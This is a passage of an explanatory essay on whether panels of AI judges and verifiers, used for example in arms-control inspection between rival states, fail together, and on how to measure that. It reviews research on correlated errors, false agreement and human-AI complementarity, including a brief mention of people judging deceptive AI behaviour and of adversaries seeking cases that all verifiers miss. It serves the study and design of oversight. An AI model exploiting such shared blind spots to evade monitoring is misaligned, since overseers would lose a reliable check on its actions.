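GPT-4 was a weak baseline here. Verga and colleagues suspected that it brought in too much outside knowledge, and telling it not to overthink raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel also cost about an eighth as much to run. These are good reasons to replace one expensive judge with three cheap ones, but they don't show that voting is much better than using the best of the three alone. The panel narrowly beat its best member in two comparisons and narrowly lost in one. It did somewhat better at ranking chatbots, where its scores correlated at 0.917 with the public's ranking, compared with 0.883 for its best members. Combining judges from different companies also reduced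 the effect of each judge's preference for its own answers.

Comparisons with the average judge are still common. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares the average bias of groups of judges with the average bias of a single judge. Such comparisons favour panels, sometimes automatically. If a panel averages its members' numerical ratings, its error on an item can't be larger than the members' average error, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and if all the errors are in the same direction, the panel's error equals the average.

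For the two rival states, though, it may be fairer to compare the panel with its average member. The state that hadn't built the best verifier might refuse to rely on it alone, even if both states knew it was the best. A panel could then be worth having even if it was slightly less accurate than its best member.

### When every model is wrong

Besides voting, a program can combine models by choosing one for each question, or by trying a cheap model first and turning to a stronger one if the first answer seems uncertain. Chen points out that no method of choosing among the models' answers can produce a right one if they are all wrong. The accuracy of any such method is therefore at most one minus the all-wrong rate, the share of cases on which every model is wrong.

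Chen measured this rate in a collection of up to 67 models from 21 developers.

| Task | Models | Questions all models got wrong | All-wrong rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0% to 8.1%) |
| Programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6% to 17.6%) |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% (up to about 3%) |
| Science, without the options | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% (6.2% to 22.0%) |

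In mathematics, the best model got 83.6% right, and no method of choosing among the 67 answers could have scored above 94.8%. The counts are small, especially for programming. The rows are also not directly comparable, because a row with more models has more chances that one of them is right. A mistake in an answer key would also look like a shared failure of all the models.

The last two rows come from the same set of science questions. When the models had to write their own answers, the all-wrong rate rose from zero to 12.7%. Five AI judges marked these answers by majority vote, so some of the failures could be marking errors. The majority vote produced 10 all-wrong questions. There were 3 if an answer counted as right when any one judge accepted it, and 19 if all five had to accept it.

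The zero for multiple choice is weak evidence that a vote would work, because 52 models guessing at random among four options would all miss a given question only about once in three million times. Guessing correctly is even easier for a verifier that answers yes or no. Ten such verifiers answering at random would all be wrong in only about one case in a thousand, but their majority vote would be useless. A high all-wrong rate therefore proves that a vote can't work well, but a low rate is little evidence that it can.

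Actual votes did much worse than the ceiling. Chen formed all 455 possible triples from 15 models. On average, the majority was less accurate than the triple's best member, by 2 points on a mixture of fairly easy questions and by 10 on harder ones, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. Voting did better among models of similar accuracy, where combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

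### What pairwise correlation leaves out

Developers often use the error correlation between pairs of models to decide whether the models are worth combining. Chen proved with two hypothetical panels of three models that these correlations don't determine how often all three are wrong at once.

| Members wrong on a case | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% of cases | never |
| One | never | 75% of cases |
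| Two | 75% of cases | never |
| Three | never | 25% of cases |

In both panels, each member is wrong half the time and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as if they were independent, so the error correlation is 0 and the effective number of votes is 3. Yet all three members are never wrong together in the first panel, while in the second they are on a quarter of cases.

The example also shows that the all-wrong rate isn't enough to judge a majority vote. The first panel has the better all-wrong rate, but its majority is wrong 75% of the time, compared with 25% for the second. For three members, the majority's error rate depends on both quantities:

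majority wrong = (sum of the three pairs' joint error rates) − 2 × (all-wrong rate).

The subtraction is necessary because a case that all three judges get wrong is counted in all three pairs but is only one failure of the vote.

The problem also occurs with real models. Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the correlations between all pairs of the 67 AI models. It predicted that all 67 would be wrong on 2.3% of the mathematics problems, less than half of the 5.2% observed. Such predictions were accurate for two models but got worse as the group grew. Chen attributes this to some problems that every model gets wrong, which correlations between pairs don't fully capture.

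### Three verifiers with a common weakness

The same idea gives a better estimate for the two states. Each of their three verifiers is wrong on 5% of sites. Suppose that 2 of those 5 percentage points come from sites that every verifier misjudges, perhaps because a building is well disguised, and that the remaining errors are independent. On the other 98% of sites, each verifier then errs with probability

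a = (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 3.06%.

The majority is wrong on all of the first group and on a few of the second:

0.02 + 0.98 × (3a² − 2a³) = 2.27%.

This is less than half of a single verifier's error rate, but about three times the 0.725% expected if the verifiers' errors were independent. Adding verifiers with the same weakness makes little difference.

| Verifiers voting | Majority wrong if independent | Majority wrong if 2 points are common to all |
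|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% |
| Three | 0.725% | 2.27% |
| Five | 0.116% | 2.03% |
| Seven | 0.019% | 2.003% |

Adding more verifiers cannot bring the error rate below 2%. Going from one verifier to three already removes about nine tenths of the errors that voting can remove.

The assumed 2 points are not especially pessimistic. They imply an error correlation of 0.39 between any two verifiers, almost exactly the average that Kohli measured. At that correlation, a majority error rate of 2.27% is close to the best possible. Any two verifiers are both wrong on 2.09% of sites, so the majority error rate is 6.27% minus twice the rate at which all three are wrong, which could be anything from 0 to 2.09%. Two states that knew only their verifiers' error rates and correlations could therefore conclude only that the majority would be wrong on between 2.1% and 6.3% of sites. At the upper end, where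 exactly two of the three verifiers make each shared mistake, voting is worse than relying on one verifier.

Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 sites are in violation, and that the error rates are the same for violating and compliant sites. If the verifiers share 2 percentage points of their error, the majority wrongly flags about 22 compliant sites, compared with about 50 for a single verifier and about 7 for three independent ones. It also catches nearly all 10 violations, but roughly 70% of the sites it flags are compliant.

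### Majority, unanimity or a single objection

The states could also change the number of "violates" votes needed for an accusation. The table shows how often they would miss a violation or accuse a compliant site under each rule.

| Votes needed to accuse | Missed violations, independent errors | False accusations, independent errors | Missed violations, 2 points common | False accusations, 2 points common |
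|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.0125% | 14.3% | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| At least two | 0.725% | 0.725% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| All three | 14.3% | 0.0125% | 10.7% | 2.0% |

None of these rules removes the common part, because all three verifiers give the same wrong answer on those sites and every rule in the table accepts a unanimous answer.

Common errors also change which rule is most attractive. If errors are independent, a state that fears cheating has a strong reason to act on a single objection, because this misses violations 58 times less often than a majority vote does. With 2 percentage points of common error, acting on a single objection lowers missed violations only from 2.3% to 2.0%, while raising false accusations from 2.3% to 10.7%. Requiring all three verifiers to object is a similarly poor trade-off for a state that mainly fears false accusations. A majority vote keeps both kinds of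 error close to their minimum. Its advantage would not hold if only two verifiers shared each mistake, because the third would object to every violation the other two missed, and acting on a single objection would catch all of those violations.

Experiments with real AI judges show the same trade-off. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, had committees of one to six models review AI-written database queries and accept a query only if no member objected. The researchers knew which queries were right because they had run all the queries on ten test databases. Larger committees accepted fewer wrong queries, but also fewer right ones. The best pairs and triples were only slightly better than the best single judge at telling right queries from wrong ones.

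The choice of voting rule matters more when judges err mostly in one direction. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied 14 models that judged AI-written feedback on school pupils' faulty programs. Most models accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. About 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge could approve almost everything and still seem very accurate. A verifier that has seen few violations might have the same weakness.

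A majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of invalid comments, because judges that detected a mistake were usually outvoted. Rejecting a comment when at least four judges objected caught 30.9% of invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of valid ones. The other 69% of invalid comments got through, mostly because fewer than four judges detected a problem. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold, just as the two states could find theirs only with sites whose true status they knew. One model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of invalid comments by itself but accepted only 83.8% of valid ones.

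## Making verifiers fail differently and checking that they do

Changing the voting rule cannot correct a mistake that all the verifiers make. The two states would need verifiers that make fewer mistakes, or different ones, and a short formula shows how much each would help. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two verifiers wrongly accept, and let ρ be the correlation between these errors. The rate of false agreement, meaning the share of false claims that both accept, is

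p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the rate at which independent verifiers would both err. The second term is the excess over that rate, and it follows from the definition of correlation, which is this excess divided by the product of the two errors' standard deviations. An error that occurs with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). If each of two verifiers accepts 5% of false claims, they both accept 0.25% of them if they are independent. At a correlation of 0.3, they both accept about 1.7%, nearly seven times as many.

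| False claims each verifier accepts | Both accept, ρ = 0 | Both accept, ρ = 0.15 | Both accept, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 6.4% | 8.8% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.96% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.31% |

If two verifiers each have a 5% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, halving the correlation lowers false agreement to 0.96%, while halving both error rates lowers it to 0.79%. Correlation matters more when the verifiers are more accurate. At ρ = 0.3, it accounts for just over half of the false agreement in the top row and almost all of it in the bottom row.

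### Fewer mistakes or different ones

Gorbett and colleagues used this formula to find out why AI models accept the same false claims. They tested 15 downloadable models from five families on true and false claims from five datasets. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activations instead of from its answer.

Pairing models from different families lowered error correlation (0.26 instead of 0.36 with one type of probe) but barely changed false agreement, which fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with that type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Two of the families had only one model each, and these less accurate models could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, mixed pairs still had about one point less false agreement with the first type of probe and the same amount with the second. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from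 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

Using verifiers from different families might reduce false agreement proportionally more when the verifiers are more accurate. The probes accepted about a fifth of false claims, so about half of their false agreement would have occurred even if their errors had been independent. For verifiers that accept only 5% of false claims, the same fall in correlation would cut false agreement by a quarter, from about 2.0% to 1.5%. This assumes that more accurate verifiers would have the same correlations, which the experiment didn't test.

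Reading activations instead of answers helped more. After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the models' answers so that both methods accepted the same number of claims, false agreement was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the first type of probe. Nearly all of the improvement came from accuracy, because the part expected under independence fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The comparison also favours the probes, which were trained on labelled examples, while the models answered without any. The researchers turned off extended reasoning, so the results don't cover models that reason at length before answering.

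Model family seems to matter more when one model checks another's work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models as problem-solvers and checkers. They measured a checker's gain as the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. Suppose 60% of solutions are right and a checker accepts 90% of the right ones. If it also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of accepted solutions are right, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones, the gain is 9 points.

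Gains were largest when the solver and checker came from different families, and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or from models in the same family. So if an AI model drafts a state's compliance report, a model from the same family is a poor choice to check it. The finding is compatible with Gorbett and colleagues' result, because the models in their study judged fixed claims that none of them had written.

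### Contradictory claims

Calculating all false agreement requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues devised a check that finds some of it without this knowledge. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one is true, and ask each verifier about the two separately. A verifier that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two verifiers each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever it is.

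One of their pairs consists of the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 and the claim that it is larger. In their example, two verifiers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, and the check detects the contradiction. In the other 4, both reject the true claim. Those answers are consistent, so the check can't distinguish them from correct ones. The check therefore shows that the rate of false agreement is at least 6%, when it is actually 10%.

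No further analysis of the same answers could prove more. When two verifiers accept the same claim in a pair, their answers are the same whether both are right or both are wrong. Without further assumptions, the only upper limit on how often they are wrong together is the share of pairs in which they accept the same claim, which is usually far too high to be useful.

The check catches more false agreements with some verifiers than with others. After the researchers removed the models' tendency to say yes, it caught 30% to 78% of false agreements among the models' answers, depending on the dataset. Among the probes, it caught 5% to 77%. A verifier that has learned to give consistent answers will seldom contradict itself, even when it is wrong, so the check catches the least among the verifiers people would most want to use.

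The two states could ask their verifiers whether a site holds at most 50 missiles and, separately, whether it holds more than 50. A verifier that said yes to both would be confused or careless. But if a well-disguised building hid ten extra missiles, all three verifiers might consistently say that the site was within the limit. The questions have to be exact opposites, because if they were "at most 50" and "at least 50", a verifier would be right to say yes to both for a site with exactly 50.

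Checking how close a probe came to rejecting a claim can reveal some of the remaining false agreements. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted by how close the less certain probe was to rejecting them. Among the 10% of claims closest to rejection, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the accepted claims. Human inspectors with limited time could start with these cases. Detectors trained on known false agreements were less dependable because they often worked poorly on new kinds of claims.

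### Different models and different training data

Researchers have measured the effects of choosing different models, using different training data and adding human judges. The case for giving verifiers different evidence or adding formal checks still rests mainly on argument.

Tieman and Markou chose panels using only the models' free-form writing, without looking at their answers to test questions. They compressed pairs of responses with software like that used for zip files, because responses that share more structure compress better together. From 38 models, they picked the five-member panels whose members wrote most differently. Majority votes by these panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from equally capable panels. The improvement is modest, but the method takes little work. Two states with one verifier each have fewer models to choose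 from, and a verifier built only to classify images may produce no writing to compare.

Changing the training data can make models' errors differ much more, at least for image recognition. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared 82 image classifiers with a standard one. Errors overlapped most when the other model was a copy of the standard one trained from a different random start. They overlapped less when the models had different settings, less again with different architectures or training objectives, and least with different datasets. Almost all of these comparisons used models of similar accuracy. The standard model was right on 76.5% of images and the model most different from it on 75.5%, but combining the two raised accuracy to 83.4%.

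This result is encouraging for verifiers trained on separate government archives. In another pair trained on different datasets, one model was better at recognising man-made objects and the other at recognising nature, which helps to explain why such pairs work well together. But the models that differed in data often differed in training objective too, so the data may not be the only reason. The researchers also combined the models' answers by confidence, which lets a more confident model override a less confident one, and a plain vote between two models can't do that. The images also belonged to 1,000 categories, which leaves more room for different mistakes than a yes-or-no question does.

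*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) reports that, in tests on data used to study algorithmic fairness, sharing training data reliably made decision systems fail the same individuals.

Separate datasets don't help with every problem, however. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how much protection several models can get from a single dataset. If the models fail because of random choices during training, retraining them with different choices can help. But if the data contain no example of some rare kind of case, none of the models can learn from the data how to recognise it, and they may all fail. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case only more data can fix this.

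Suppose that one in 1,000 training examples shows a rare type of violation, and that a verifier recognises this type if it has seen at least one example of it. A random dataset of 1,000 training examples has a 37% chance of containing no examples of this type.

| How three verifiers train | All three miss the type | At least two miss it |
|---|---|---|
| On the same 1,000 examples | 37% | 37% |
| On 1,000 different examples each | 5% | 31% |
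| On all 3,000 examples together | 5% | 5% |

With separate data, all three verifiers are unlikely to miss the violation, but the majority vote fails if two of them do. Pooling the examples works much better, though it would also pass any wrong labels on to all three verifiers, which separate data would help prevent. Rival states therefore have a reason to share confirmed examples of rare violations, even if they keep the rest of their archives apart.

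Attempts to make models differ on purpose have achieved less. Earlier researchers trained models to give different outputs, but the results were mixed because this often made the models less accurate. Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, instead trained image models to represent images differently inside the network. This improved the models' combined accuracy but only slightly reduced the number of errors they shared.

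Instructions are an even weaker way to make verifiers fail differently. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes attempts to make OpenAI's GPT-5 models err differently from human forecasters. On one set of forecasts, telling a model to rely on different information raised the correlation between its errors and people's from 0.963 to 0.967. (Both figures are probably inflated, like Spiro's, because both errors are calculated from the same outcome.) Telling it to argue against the obvious answer lowered the correlation to 0.498, but combining its forecasts with people's still improved accuracy by less than 1%. On a second set, the same instruction made the correlation negative, but the combined forecasts improved only slightly, partly because the model's own forecasts got worse.

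### Human inspectors

People are the most obvious source of mistakes that differ from an AI's, and pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one had worked well on two of three contest problems. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested people as judges, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI model or an unsafe plan. Groups of three people, voting without AI help, were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The error correlation between people and either Sonnet or Gemini was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models.

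Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or Sonnet would have been right 78% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried to approximate that knowledge with several rules for choosing between the human and the AI answer, which they tested on 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources.

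People were less useful as a check when they had AI assistance. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, they gave the right answer 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% of the time when Sonnet suggested three possible answers with reasons. A different kind of help from Gemini had a similar effect, even though it raised people's overall accuracy by 2 points. The researchers didn't design these comparisons to prove cause and effect, but the fall was large with both kinds of help. Inspectors meant to catch a verifier's mistakes should therefore record their own judgement before they see its verdict.

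The experiment closest to satellite inspection used photographs like those people submit in consumer and insurance disputes. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) mixed 200 real photographs with 1,200 AI-made imitations and asked 136 people and four AI models (three American, one Chinese) which were real. Correctness on each image correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between one model and another, but at only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models.

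All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with the 9.9% expected if they had failed independently. Most of this excess arose because some image generators' fakes were harder to catch than others'. The fakes came from six generators, and the models caught nearly all the images from one but only 6% from another. If the models had failed independently on each generator's images, all four would still have missed roughly 30% of the fakes, as calculated from the published rates for each generator. Replacing one of the models with a similar one would probably have helped little.

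People caught 48.5% of the fakes that the models found hardest. They also called 36% of the real photographs fake, whereas the models never did, so people did little better than guessing on the hardest images. Low correlation is therefore not enough, since the errors of someone who tosses a coin are uncorrelated with everyone else's, but adding that person to a panel does not help. Shi and colleagues' result is more encouraging, because their groups of people were nearly as accurate as the models. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025), a study of bias in judgements about headlines, also reports that mixed groups of people and AI models did better than groups of either kind alone.

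Trained image analysts would presumably do better than the untrained people in these experiments. But they might also share more mistakes with the verifiers if the verifiers learned from labels that analysts wrote.

### Different evidence and formal checks

Giving verifiers different evidence resembles Littlewood and colleagues' reactor example, in which one program reads temperature and the other pressure. One verifier could see ordinary photographs, another radar images and a third records of electricity use. A painted decoy that fools a camera might not fool radar, though both could miss an underground hall. Instructing GPT-5 to rely on different information failed, but that doesn't count against this idea, because the model's designers hadn't given it a new source. The failure does suggest that the states would need to supply different evidence, not just tell the verifiers to focus on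 different parts of the same image.

Formal checks, which are mathematical proofs that a program meets a precise specification, offer a different kind of protection. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) considers a one-out-of-two system in which program A is complex and program B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it might contain no faults.

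If B is perfect, the pair never fails. If B isn't perfect, the worst that can happen is that it fails whenever A does. The probability that the pair fails is therefore at most

(A's failure rate) × (the probability that B is not perfect).

If A fails on one case in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B has a fault, the pair fails on at most one case in 100,000. Unlike the multiplication that Knight and Leveson's experiment discredited, this one doesn't assume that A and B fail on different inputs, because B's perfection is a property of the program and doesn't vary from input to input. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends this work to a simple program that is only "quasi-perfect".

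The weak point is the 1%, which is an expert's degree of belief, not a measured frequency. Nobody could plausibly make such a claim about a large neural network that interprets satellite images. It would be more plausible for a short program that compares a meter reading with a limit, or checks that a state's declared totals add up. Even a perfect program, though, would not detect that someone had connected the meter to the wrong cable.

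Programs that check proofs can have bugs. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a false proof could pass two separately written checkers by exploiting unrelated bugs in them. Other checkers are less independent. One is a translation of the official checker into another language, and it probably shares some of the original's bugs, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*.

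### How many test cases it takes

The states will want to test whether their efforts to make the verifiers differ have worked. They should count joint errors directly rather than try to measure independence, because measures of independence depend on the baseline chosen for comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyses the leaderboard answers that Kim and colleagues used. When it accounts for differences in question difficulty, much of the excess correlation disappears, and for some pairs of models it becomes slightly negative.

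This doesn't prove that the models were independent. Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the same models' answers, so a mistake that all the models shared made the question look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed uncorrelated. When they added other companies' models, which got different questions wrong, the similarity between OpenAI's models became visible. If two verifiers both miss a violation, it gets through whatever the reason, but the reason matters for choosing a remedy, since a different model may not help with a question that is hard for every model.

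About 3,000 representative cases on which two verifiers are never both wrong give 95% confidence that their joint error rate is below one in 1,000. If the rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance that n random cases contain no joint error would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n reaches 2,995.

| Joint errors occur in fewer than | Cases needed, with no joint error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 cases | 299 |
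| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

Showing that the joint error rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases if no joint errors turn up, and about 4,700 if one does. To measure how often verifiers wrongly agree that a site complies, we need all of these cases to be violations. If one site in 100 is in violation, a random sample would need about 300,000 sites to include 3,000 violations.

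Detecting a harmful correlation between verifiers takes far fewer cases. Two verifiers that each miss 5% of violations, with a correlation of 0.3, would both miss about 5 of 300 known violations. Independent verifiers would both miss fewer than one on average, and five or more only about once in a thousand such tests. The estimate would be rough, since 5 out of 300 is consistent with a true rate between about 0.5% and 4%, but it would still give the states enough reason not to rely on the independence calculation.

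Very high reliability, however, is impractical to confirm by testing. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

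N-version programming seemed to offer a way to show that software is extremely reliable without extremely long tests, but the argument depends entirely on the versions failing independently. Suppose that each of three versions fails once in a million runs, a rate testers can measure. If the failures are independent, a majority of the versions fails about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that gives a failure probability of about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, Butler and Finelli put the possible failure probability anywhere between zero and about 1% per hour.

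To verify independence first, testers would have to show that joint failures are extremely rare, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, any two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose joint failures actually occur once in 10 million hours. In a 100-year test, testers would have about a 92% chance of seeing none, and they might conclude that the versions were independent. They would then overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

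Experiments can therefore show that versions are dependent, as Knight and Leveson's did, but not that they are independent enough for such extreme requirements. Butler and Finelli didn't think a more sophisticated model of joint failures would help, because checking its assumptions would take the same impossible amount of testing. A system of several versions may still be extremely reliable, but tests of feasible length can't establish that it is. AI verifiers that are wrong on 5% of sites are far from this level of reliability, so for now the argument mostly limits what their builders may promise.

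### Test cases from both sides

Rival states have a particular reason to test their verifiers together. Neither will believe the other's claims about its own verifier, but both can believe results on cases whose answers they both know. These cases could come from sites that inspectors from both countries have visited, or from mock-ups the two countries build together. Each state could contribute half the cases, so that neither could fill the test with cases that suit its own verifier.

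Developers of proof checkers already do something similar. Lean Kernel Arena runs separately written checkers on the same public tests and publishes the results. The organisers particularly want more tests that a checker should reject, just as the two states would particularly need confirmed violations. Results are comparable only within one round, because the checkers and tests keep changing. Verifiers would also need new tests after retraining, since a new version might share new weaknesses with the others.

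Public tests suit proof checkers better than trained models, whose training data may include the tests and their answers. The states could instead leave their test cases with the outside body until all three verifiers had returned their verdicts. They would then publish each verifier's errors, the errors shared by each pair and the rate at which all three were wrong, with separate figures for missed violations and false accusations. Sorting the shared errors by cause, such as cloud cover or camouflage, would show where the states need another kind of evidence or a human inspector.

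A few hundred such cases could reveal a serious shared weakness for the states to fix. They would be less useful for estimating how often the verifiers will fail in practice, because mock-ups may be easier to judge than real sites. A party trying to deceive the verifiers would also look for cases that they all get wrong, so random tests understate the risk.
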